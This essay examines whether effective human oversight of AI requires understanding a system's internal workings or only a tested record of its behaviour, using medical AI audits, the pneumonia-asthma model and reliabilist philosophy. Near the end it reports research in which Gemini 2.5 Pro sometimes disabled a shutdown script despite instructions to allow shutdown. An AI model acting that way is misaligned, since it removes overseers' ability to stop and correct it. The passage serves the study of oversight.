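# Does effective human oversight of AI require understanding how the system works, or only a record of how it behaves?

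## What overseers do and what they can know about a system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system, to reduce harm, by people who can intervene in its operation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for every system the Act classes as high-risk. An overseer may be a clinician checking one output or a regulator judging a whole system. Either way, the overseer must decide when to accept the system's output, when to override it and when to stop the system. People disagree about what an overseer must know to decide well. Some think the overseer must understand the system's inner workings. Others think a tested record of its outputs is enough, or that the useful thing to know is where the system fails.

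### Monitoring, intervening and reducing harm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as work assigned to someone who is trained for it and has a position in an organisation. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Interventions range from correcting one output to withdrawing the system. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so adding a reviewer to a hospital's rota is not enough if outcomes stay the same.

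In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for governance or review after the event. By their definition, a doctor who overrides an output before it reaches the patient is exercising control. The broader definition of oversight covers both activities, and it suits a question about knowledge because both require some knowledge.

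Gaube and colleagues use the example of a radiologist who reads emergency head scans with the help of a tool that flags bleeding inside the skull. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm. In handover, the radiologist takes over when the tool fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when a tool meant for adults is given a child's scan. In error detection, she must notice a wrong output among many right ones and decide whether to override it. In synergy, she and the tool together do better than either would alone. This requires her to overrule the tool when it is wrong and accept its output when it is right, because overriding a correct flag can also harm a patient.

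### The success rate, and what calibration adds

*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examined qER, a commercial bleed detector used by a British company that reads scans remotely for hospitals. Thirty radiologists reviewed 1,315 scans from 44 hospitals and compared their own readings with the tool's output. Four of the seven authors worked for the tool's maker, and the reviewers could see the tool's output as they judged the scans, which may have nudged them towards agreeing with it.

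| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 69 | 165 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |
| Total | 112 | 1,203 | 1,315 |

The tool agreed with the radiologists on 93.5% of scans, but because bleeds were rare, it would have agreed on 91.5% even if it had never flagged anything. It was right on 58% of the scans it flagged and 98.6% of the scans it didn't.

The radiologist can use a success rate to predict how many errors the tool will make, but not which scans it will get wrong. In the next thousand scans like these, she can expect about 52 false alarms and 12 missed bleeds, which is useful to whoever plans the staffing or decides whether to buy the tool.

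Her expectations are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that those she trusts at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Suppose she has heard that the tool is right more than nine times in ten, so she trusts every flag at 90%. She expects 10 false alarms in 100 flags but, at the audit's rate, gets 42. She would be calibrated if she trusted each flag at 58%.

Calibration on average is a modest achievement, though. Suppose 30 of those 100 flags are on scans that the patient's movement blurred, and that 6 of those 30 are genuine, compared with 52 of the other 70. A radiologist who gives every flag a 58% chance of being genuine is calibrated. A colleague who gives flags on blurred scans a 20% chance and flags on sharp scans a 74% chance is also calibrated, but has a far better idea of which flags to double-check.

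People's initial estimates of an AI's accuracy are poorly calibrated. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how another player had done on the same set. People who got no feedback rated an AI player 3.0 questions above themselves on average, and a human player 0.8 above. Those who got feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, but after sixteen sets they still rated the more accurate AI players about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate human players.

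A success rate also depends on the patients and scanner used to measure it. Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, tested another bleed detector, RAPID ICH, on 844 emergency scans from one Danish hospital. When American regulators cleared the version tested, its reported specificity, the share of bleed-free scans it left unflagged, was 94.3%. At the Danish hospital it was 74%, and 203 of the tool's 258 flags were false. The maker has since released a version with better figures at clearance. Still, a radiologist at the Danish hospital who relied on the original figure would have greatly underestimated how often the tool flagged bleed-free scans, and she could not have discovered this from the figure alone.

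### The error boundary

A system's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those on which it errs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) write this boundary as a function *f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), which is true if model *h* gives the correct output for input *x* and false if it does not. The overseer has her own version, *m*(*x*′), which marks the inputs on which she trusts the model. Here *x*′ stands for the features she can see, which may differ from those the model uses. Where her version differs from the true boundary, she accepts wrong outputs or rejects correct ones.

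Pettet and colleagues sorted qER's errors by cause. Of its 69 false alarms, 21 came from movement during the scan, 15 from tumours that look as dense as fresh blood and 14 from calcified tissue. Nine of the 16 missed bleeds were subarachnoid (in the space around the brain), and the reviewers called eight of these small or tiny. A radiologist can use this list to judge when qER is more likely to be wrong about a particular scan, which she could not do from its success rate alone. She has reason to doubt a flag beside a calcified structure, and the absence of a flag is only weak evidence against a very small bleed.

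Some of these patterns hold across evaluations. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* also reports that calcification and tumours caused 23 of 46 false alarms, and that almost all the missed bleeds were minor. But the most common cause in the Danish hospital, with 71 of 203 false alarms, was a thickening of the membrane around the brain, which hardly appears in the British list. An overseer therefore has to learn where her own tool fails on her own patients.

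The British list also doesn't give a full boundary, because it counts errors by cause but leaves out how often the tool got blurred scans right. The reviewers rated two of the tool's finds as especially good, and one was a bleed in a surgical cavity on a scan with movement artefacts. A radiologist who dismissed every flag on a blurred scan would have dismissed that correct one too. Bansal and colleagues call this kind of boundary stochastic, meaning that the features the overseer can see do not cleanly separate successes from errors.

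### The device model

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught people about a fictional control panel using a diagram of its main parts and the links between them, without explaining how any part worked inside. This simple kind of knowledge is called a device model.

In qER, a neural network trained to detect bleeding takes in the scan and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The software compares this with a threshold and, if the score is high enough, adds a priority flag to the radiologist's worklist, together with an image that outlines the suspected bleed.

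Because the radiologist knows the parts, she can predict what will happen when someone changes one of them. If the hospital lowers the threshold, she will see more flags, more of them false, and fewer missed bleeds. She also knows that an unflagged scan may have scored just under the threshold or close to zero, and that both look the same in her worklist. A night without flags may mean a run of healthy patients or a broken connection. In the Danish hospital, only images reconstructed in slices 5 mm thick went to the tool, so a bleed visible only on thinner slices would never have reached the network. Knowing a system's error boundary in one configuration is not enough, alone, to predict how that boundary will move when the configuration changes.

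### Mechanistic understanding

A device model represents the network as a single component. Mechanistic understanding is a correct causal account of the internal computation that turns the scan into a score, including which image features the network responds to and how it combines them.

Understanding a system's computations also lets overseers predict what it will do in cases unlike any that anyone has tried. Imagine two networks that give the same output on every scan in the audit. One responds to the shape and density of clotted blood. The other responds partly to a faint pattern left by one make of scanner, which happened to accompany bleeds in its training data. The networks have the same success rate, device model and observed errors, but their outputs would start to differ when the hospital bought a different scanner. Someone who understood the computations could foresee this, while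 anyone else would have to think of the right test beforehand or wait for the mistakes.

However, deeper knowledge of a system does not automatically provide the shallower kinds. An overseer with a perfect account of the network would still need to know what kinds of patients come in to work out the tool's success rate. A radiologist can also learn where the tool errs without knowing that it uses a threshold.

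### Why the makers cannot simply look it up

Trade secrecy hides part of how these tools work. Antulov and colleagues note that the makers of commercial bleed detectors do not fully disclose their training methods or data. But full disclosure would not remove the main difficulty in understanding them.

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes each rule and another programmer can read it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, the developers feed in scans that experts have already labelled. An automatic procedure measures how far each score is from the label, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats the process many times. The developers wrote that procedure, but nobody wrote the computation it produced. They can print every weight, but the weights don't describe the tool in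 terms of blood, bone or blur. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the Center for Humane Technology as saying that AI systems are "more 'grown' or 'trained' than they are programmed".

Developers must therefore test their own system to find out what it has learned, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) points out. The problem is worse for larger systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can have hundreds of billions of weights. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), Liao and Vaughan found no technique that gave a complete picture of the reasoning behind such a model's output, and they warned that some promising ways of looking inside could mislead. They added that even a model's creators cannot fully anticipate what it can do until they observe it.

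So the makers' knowledge of a system is largely of its behaviour, plus a very good device model. This matters to the dispute about oversight because, if overseers needed a full mechanistic understanding, hardly anyone, including the makers, could properly oversee a large neural network.

### Two meanings of "mental model"

Much of the apparent disagreement about what overseers need comes from different uses of the phrase "mental model". A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, used to predict what the system will do. Bansal and colleagues focus on the person's picture of when the AI errs. Kieras and Bovair mean "simply the user's knowledge of the internal mechanisms of the system". Liao and Vaughan distinguish a functional mental model, which covers what a system can do and how to use it, from a structural one, which covers how and why it works.

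Few studies are so careful. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 experiments and field studies and found that use of the term "mental model" was fragmented. Some of the mental models in those studies were neither functional nor structural, because people pictured the AI by analogy or as a kind of person. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list differing methods, including interviews, prediction tests and free drawing, and observe that each rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is. A prediction test mostly captures expectations about behaviour, whereas a drawing of the system is more likely to show beliefs about its parts.

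One researcher can thus show that overseers do better with a good mental model, meaning that they know when to distrust the output, and another can cite the result as proof that overseers must know how the system works. The reverse mistake is just as easy. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give the example of a programmer who sends confidential data to an outside company because they wrongly believe that an AI coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's .gitignore, a list of files to leave out of version control. A test of how well the programmer predicts errors in the agent's code would not reveal this false belief about what the agent can access.

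### Necessary, sufficient, and for what

Even with the phrase clarified, researchers disagree about what overseers need to know. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) makes "epistemic access" one of four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must know enough about the risk and about the action that would reduce it, but this knowledge need not be perfect. Manheim and Homewood are more specific. They think overseers generally need to understand a system's inputs and outputs, its components and how these interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. That is close to a device model plus some knowledge of behaviour.

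The question is which grade of knowledge is necessary for each task of oversight, and which is sufficient. A grade is necessary if overseers who lack it cannot reduce harm, however well they know the system in other ways. It is sufficient if overseers can reduce harm with that grade and nothing deeper. The answer may differ between taking over from a failed tool, catching one wrong flag and improving on the tool's own results. It may differ again for a safety officer who watches the tool's performance over months, or for a regulator who decides whether hospitals may use it.

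## The case that a good track record is enough

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody understood. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London drew on this history to argue that doctors may also rely on an AI system whose workings they cannot inspect, as long as someone has tested it properly. On this view, the radiologist with the bleed detector needs good evidence that the tool is right about scans like hers, but she does not need to know how its network turns a scan into a score.

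### The argument from medicine

London argues against the idea that experts must be able to explain their recommendations. That requirement suits structural engineering, where experts know almost all the causes that matter and can say why a bridge will bear its load. Medical knowledge has far more gaps. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, quote London's description of it as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". In other words, doctors often know that patients who take a drug do better, but have no theory that explains why.

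Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. Doctors also relied on a theory of drug action when they treated end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. This treatment harmed patients and used up scarce resources.

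A defender of understanding can object that these theories were false, and that only a correct account counts as mechanistic understanding. But the surgeons could not tell that their theory was false until trials contradicted it. A good trial is usually a better guide than a theory it contradicts, which is enough to support London's argument.

London argues that even accurate systems need safeguards. Regulators should restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect how varied real patients are, and look for conditions under which it becomes inaccurate. Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow people forward in time and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should then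 keep auditing it as their circumstances change.

The British audit of qER falls well short of this because it did not follow what happened to the patients. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a trial that comes closer. Lång and colleagues randomly assigned 80,033 women in a breast screening programme to have their scans read by two people or by one person with an AI system. In the initial results, the two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the staff who used AI had a much lighter workload.

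Ratti and Zuchowski nevertheless doubt that AI systems are enough like drugs for the same trials to be enough. Experience has shown that trials work for drugs even when nobody knows how the drug works, but this doesn't mean they will work equally well for software. Suppose a system learns to diagnose COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell, and the virus then mutates so that fewer patients have those symptoms. As with a network that responds to one make of scanner, someone who knew what the system relied on could predict the fall in accuracy, but the trial results alone would not reveal it.

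Their remedy is to borrow from medicine more than just the clinical trial. A drug is useful only with information about dose, timing and suitable patients. Developers could likewise describe the data they trained an AI system on, its intended users and purpose, and how they balanced false alarms against missed cases. A hospital could then compare its own circumstances with those in which the system had worked.

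### Reliable processes and reliable algorithms

The philosophical theory behind this view is reliabilism. Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know why the process works. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. You can expect another good cup tomorrow from a reliable machine, but not from an unreliable one that made a good cup today by luck.

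Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had raised the problem that a large simulation takes too many steps for any human to check them all, so if justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the result. In response, Durán and Formanek look for justification outside the computation, in tests against measurements, agreement between differently built models, the past successes and failures of the methods used, and expert judgement.

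Goldman doesn't ask people to show that the process behind their belief is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for trusting their methods of checking. For instance, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is useless if the random number generator that sets the starting positions doesn't produce random numbers. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

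This requirement partly answers an objection in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) that reliabilism excuses people from reflecting on the grounds of their beliefs, even though human knowledge has grown because people examine and improve those grounds. A computational reliabilist does examine the grounds, which consist of tests and methods and need not include the details of the computation.

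Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sets out two rival definitions of justification. Under the first, which relies on transparency, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if someone shows, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that account. Under the second, which Durán defends, the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have designed, coded and maintained it using what he calls reliability indicators.

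Durán asks for more than a good record. An algorithm must have a propensity to be right, meaning that it would usually give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases if they arose. A bleed detector might have a perfect record only because the hospital has so far sent it easy scans. It lacks the propensity if it would fail on the harder scans that other emergency patients will need. The record is evidence of the propensity, and its strength as evidence depends on how the tested cases compare with the ones to come.

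Durán groups the indicators into three types:

- Technical indicators concern how well the algorithm performs and how carefully people built and tested it. They include accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and the history of the methods used. Durán's example of failure here is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses of radiation after its makers had tested its software inadequately.
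- Scientific indicators concern how well the algorithm fits established knowledge. Its developers may have built theories or causal models into it, and experts in the field may have helped to choose its data and categories.
- Social indicators concern what happens when other people scrutinise the algorithm and its outputs, for example through debate, further experiments and attempts to replicate results.

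He illustrates the social type with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. The researchers largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory work supported their proposal. The debate helped establish which patients the system's suggestion was reliable for.

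### A classifier that scored well and was still unreliable

Durán's main example of why accuracy isn't enough is a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built it in 2016, using more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted for crimes. The network had an AUC of 0.954, the chance that it ranks a random photo from the criminal group above a random one from the other group. Durán loosely reads this as classifying about 95% of the photos correctly.

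Wu and Zhang also checked that the network had not memorised its examples. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. They took account of lighting, camera angle and clothing, and found that accuracy stayed high when they changed the network's design.

Durán still judges the classifier unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang did not connect their categories to any research on these. He adds that developers can raise accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings, and that a false theory can produce good predictions, as it did when astronomers thought the planets circled the Earth.

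Durán also thinks that transparency would not have helped, because it would have been circular for Wu and Zhang to justify a verdict by pointing to the calculations behind it. This seems to overlook that someone who learned that the network had called a man a criminal because of the curve of his mouth would have a good reason to reject the verdict. Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of post hoc explanation could argue along these lines.

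There is also a tension with his own definition, because if the classifier gave true outputs most of the time, it would seem to be reliable, whatever criminologists thought of it. The tension eases because the test measured only how well the network reproduced the labels in one collection of photos, not how often it would be right about people outside that collection.

The difference could be large. About four in ten of the photos came from the criminal group. Suppose the network did classify 95% of each group correctly, and the police used it on 1,000 people, of whom 10 were criminals. It would flag nine or ten of the criminals and about 50 of the other 990 people, so about five in six flags would be wrong. An overseer could work this out from how Wu and Zhang chose their photos and labels, without knowing anything about how the network works internally.

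### Do the further indicators bring mechanism back in?

Some of Durán's indicators sound like knowledge of how a system works. The technical ones include the choice of architecture, and the scientific ones include any causal models that developers have built in. If an overseer needs those, reliabilism may seem to require understanding after all.

But most of this knowledge is about the world or about how people built the system. For example, someone can know how a drug acts on a virus without knowing how a network came to recommend the drug. Ratti and Zuchowski make the same distinction, arguing that people can judge whether a system's purpose fits the knowledge and norms of a field even if its computation remains opaque.

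Understanding and track record sometimes overlap. BenevolentAI's developers built in known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs, so part of its mechanism was familiar. Durán compares it with an imaginary version that merely analyses data and suggests a drug. He says researchers would not be justified in taking that suggestion at face value, but could be justified in believing it after relating it to what they knew about the disease and running some clinical trials. A neural network that has learned to spot bleeds from labelled scans is closer to the imaginary version, so its overseers depend more on testing from outside.

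Alvarado (2024) argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. A system's reliability does depend on its internal features, since a network with different weights would behave differently. But it is less clear that people must know those features to have good evidence that the system is reliable. A driver can have excellent evidence that a car's brakes work without knowing how they are made.

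The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a harder case. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes how the rocket's makers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Durán says that formal verification, a mathematical check of a program against its specification, would have caught the fault, so one of his remedies requires someone to examine the code. A simulated flight on the new trajectory could also have exposed the fault, but only if the engineers had thought to run one.

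### Rare disasters and disagreements

Humphreys also objects that a single serious error can be grounds for no longer regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it hardly changes the success rate. For example, a face-recognition algorithm might almost always identify the right suspect but once place an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

Durán finds the challenge compelling. He attributes such errors to a missing, incorrect or inadequate reliability indicator, and he looks for conditions under which people should suspend or revise their trust. This approach suits overseers because a simple success rate counts every missed bleed equally, even though missing one large bleed may matter more than missing several tiny ones.

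Another difficulty arises when the overseer and the system disagree. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a specialist who favours one treatment while the system recommends another. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable. But often nobody knows which is more reliable, and the answer may depend on which group of patients is used to compare them. The specialist also cannot question the system about its reasoning as she could a colleague.

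In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism. They argue that a system's reliability justifies believing its results, but that doctors must still deliberate before acting on them. Some other ethicists who commented on the article doubted that computational reliabilism could replace transparency. Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Response to our reviewers* that transparency has problems of its own. One is a regress, because if one algorithm explains another, people need a reason to trust the explanation too.

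They accept Thomas Grote's proposal that a medical system should report how uncertain it is, and count this as another reliability indicator. They agree with Grote and with Véliz and colleagues that how much weight doctors should give to these systems is still an open question. They also agree with a third commentator, Lang, that doctors need not become programmers. But doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good enough, and they should notice if their own skills are declining.

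Even the leading defenders of reliabilism expect a doctor to know more than the system's success rate. The radiologist must recognise a badly blurred scan and a flag that makes no anatomical sense, but she doesn't need to know what happens inside the network.

### Trusting people without knowing their neurons

Patients trust surgeons without understanding how a surgeon's brain works. If a good record and proper training are enough for a surgeon, it seems unfair to demand that we understand how a machine works. London makes a version of this argument about clinical judgement. Doctors constantly adjust treatments for patients who differ from those in clinical trials, and neither they nor anyone else can fully explain how they do it. The reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones they acted on. Researchers can at least run the same test on a computer system thousands of times.

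One reply is that we know a great deal about other people because we share their psychology. We know they get tired and distracted, and roughly what they find difficult. A surgeon who can perform a complicated operation can almost certainly tell an adult from a child. We cannot safely make such inferences about a neural network, which may do well on hard cases and then fail on an easy one for a reason we would not think of.

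*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that tests of large language models' outputs mostly show whether the answers resemble those that people would give, and that a model can pass without the abilities people normally need to answer well, such as keeping track of their own uncertainty. An examiner who passes a medical student can assume many abilities that the exam didn't cover, but has much less reason to assume them in a model that passes the same exam.

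A chatbot can answer questions about a diagnosis, as a colleague can, but this narrows the gap only a little because its answer may be a post hoc explanation that doesn't match the computation. People's explanations can be inaccurate too, though we have had a lifetime of practice at judging them.

The reply shows that a machine needs a longer and more varied record than a person does, because we start with fewer well-founded expectations about it, but not that we need to understand its computation. Long before anyone studied neurons, people knew from observing behaviour that they make mistakes when they are tired. Overseers could in principle gain similar knowledge of an AI system, though it might become outdated each time developers changed the system.

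### From reliable tools to reliable teams

When an AI tool and a radiologist have both examined a patient's scan, the patient cares whether the two together are reliable. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) extend computational reliabilism to this case in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They argue that a third party, such as a patient or regulator, is justified in accepting a human-AI team's prediction if and only if it comes from a reliable interaction between the human and the AI.

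One sign of reliability is complementarity, or synergy, which means that a person and an AI tool together have a lower error on a set of cases than either has alone. The British audit of qER cannot show whether this happens, because it did not separately measure how well the radiologists did without the tool.

Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity as evidence of reliability, but not as necessary or sufficient for it. If the AI never made a mistake, no team could beat it, yet a team in which the person always deferred to it would still be reliable. Two poor performers might do slightly better together than alone and still be wrong most of the time.

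The gain from teamwork must also justify the resources it takes. Suppose a radiologist alone makes 20 errors in 1,000 scans, an AI tool alone makes 40, and the two together make 15. The team makes 5 fewer errors than the radiologist, the better of the two. If working together takes 10 extra staff hours, the team avoids half an error per extra hour. A hospital that requires at least one per hour would call this inefficient, but a hospital with more staff might accept it.

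A person and an AI working together can be more reliable than the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues describe a mathematics student who uses a free chatbot that often makes mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations, tests unusual cases and compares its answers with his textbooks. A classmate who copies his homework therefore has some reason to trust it, but not a strong one, because nobody has properly validated the chatbot for the task.

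This extension makes the track record more useful to people outside the team, but it helps the overseer less. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, once the right answers are known. It therefore cannot help the radiologist decide whether to override the flag in front of her. They count training in how the system fails and when to override it among the signs of a reliable team, so the overseer they have in mind already knows more than how often the tool is right.

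## The case that overseers must know how the system works

Some people think that even a long and varied track record leaves out things an overseer needs to know. They want mechanistic understanding mainly because it would let people predict what a system will do in conditions nobody has observed, notice when it reaches right answers for wrong reasons, find and repair its faults, and detect dangerous tendencies before they show in its behaviour. These tasks require different depths of understanding, often by different people.

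### Predicting what nobody has observed

An engineer who knows how a bridge carries its load can work out whether it will bear a lorry heavier than any that has crossed it. Ten thousand safe crossings by lighter lorries do not show whether it will, because the bridge might be near its limit or far from it. A hospital has the same problem when it buys a new scanner and does not know whether its AI bleed detector relied on some quirk of the old scanner.

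The argument is strongest when the explanation of how the system works is complete. An engineer who analyses all of a bridge's girders correctly but overlooks a rusted bolt will confidently make a wrong prediction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a modest version of this idea using sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people can interpret. They expected a classifier built from such features to handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than other classifiers. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), this turned out to be largely false. The result shows that a little understanding does not guarantee better predictions. It does not refute the argument, because a classifier that people can interpret is far from a full causal account of the model.

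### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In the mid-1990s, researchers in an American project trained models to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The neural networks were the most accurate. Verma and Gill (2021) give the networks' AUC, the measure Wu and Zhang used for their face classifier, as 0.86. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a fixed weight, scored 0.77. On another set of patients, the gap between the two methods was only about 0.02.

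The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky for real patients, because a different model, made of readable if-then rules, included a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the original networks, explains why in his slides *Transparent ML* (2017). People with asthma often seek care sooner, and doctors, who considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to send home, they would have withdrawn the care that was keeping these patients alive.

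The model estimated the probability that a patient with given features would die under usual care, but the decision depends on the probability that the same patient would die if sent home. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under usual care, compared with 10% of similar patients without asthma, and that 20% of those with asthma would die if sent home. A model that predicts 5% for the patients with asthma is accurate on the hospital's records, and on records from any other hospital that treats asthma the same way, but 5% is only a quarter of their risk if sent home. Caruana points out that researchers could not ethically collect the missing data, because they would have to send people with asthma home and count the deaths.

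Researchers at Microsoft and Cornell later applied a more readable method, the generalised additive model, to the same data. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, *b* is a constant, the *x*s are the patient's features and the *f*s are curves the model has learned. Anyone can plot the curve for age or read off the contribution of asthma. If asthma contributed −0.7, it would halve the odds of death, reducing a 10% risk to about 5%. Someone who reads these curves has mechanistic understanding of the model, because the sum is the whole computation.

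This model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It had also learned the asthma pattern, and it rated patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease as lower risk too. This supports one of Caruana's worries, that a neural network with the asthma problem fixed might still contain other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for.

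London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, replies that the model was right about how patients fared under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. Caruana (2022) largely agrees in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calling the original model correct for insurers, who want to forecast deaths under usual care, but saying that it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

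If London is right, an overseer could have foreseen the danger without looking inside the model. She would have needed to know that it predicted death under usual care, and that hospitals gave patients with asthma more care than other patients. She could also have tested a neural network from outside by giving it the same patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without. With a few dozen features, she could check each one in minutes, but there would be far too many combinations to check.

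But the researchers could have done all this, and it was the readable rule that alerted them. The example is therefore good evidence that reading a model helps people notice faults that accuracy tests miss, but it does not prove that reading is the only way to find them. Reading the model was also not enough by itself, because someone who did not know how hospitals treat asthma might have taken the rule for a medical discovery.

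### Evidence of mechanism in medicine

Philosophers of medicine have a related dispute over when doctors may conclude that one thing causes another. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that a causal claim normally needs both statistical evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that links them. This is now called the Russo-Williamson thesis. Without evidence of a mechanism, it is hard to rule out that a third factor explains the correlation, or to know whether the correlation will hold for other patients.

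A standard example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a Vienna maternity clinic. In 1847 he had the staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from over 11% in 1846 to under 2% in 1848. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because he could not offer a mechanism that fitted the medicine of the time. The profession accepted it only after germ theory supplied one. This fits Russo and Williamson's account of how doctors establish causes, but it also counts against requiring a mechanism, because women kept dying while doctors waited for one.

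Those who think overseers must know how a system works can accommodate London's aspirin example by requiring only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full account of it.

The thesis helps explain why the pneumonia model suited insurers but not hospitals. An insurer who forecasts deaths makes no causal claim, so the statistics are enough. A hospital that sends patients with asthma home because of the model's estimate assumes they would survive without the extra treatment. The hospital has overlooked how its own staff respond to asthma, and a complete account of a neural network's arithmetic would not have revealed that mechanism.

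The thesis gives weaker support to the idea that overseers must know the mechanism inside the AI system. Medical researchers cannot treat the same patient twice under identical conditions, but an engineer can run one scan through a network a thousand times, changing a single detail each time. If the score changes, she knows the detail caused it. To extend the finding to very different scans, she would still need some understanding of the mechanism or more tests.

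### Finding a fault and repairing it

An overseer may know that a system is wrong without knowing how to fix it. An additive model is easy to fix because each feature has its own term. For example, Caruana's model behaved oddly for patients over 100, and Caruana corrected it by preventing the predicted risk from falling as age increased. Verma and Gill note that the researchers in the 1990s chose logistic regression for real patients because they could easily adjust its weight for asthma.

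A neural network usually has no single weight for asthma. Deleting asthma from the patients' records and retraining the network might not help, because it could learn the same pattern from related details, such as an obstructed airway.

Knowing the cause of a fault also helps an overseer judge how far the fault extends. If a bleed detector misses an obvious bleed, the radiologist can correct that result, but she cannot tell whether the error was a rare accident or will recur on every scan from the same machine. Someone who traced the error to its cause could tell her whether to watch for certain scans or stop using the tool.

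However, people can sometimes find the cause of a behaviour without looking inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave the model maths problems and told it that it would shut down before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it could not reconcile the instruction to finish the problems with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

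The researchers found a causal explanation, tested it with an intervention and fixed the behaviour without examining the network's internal activity, so this repair did not require mechanistic understanding. But the method depends on the model writing out reasoning that reflects what drives its behaviour.

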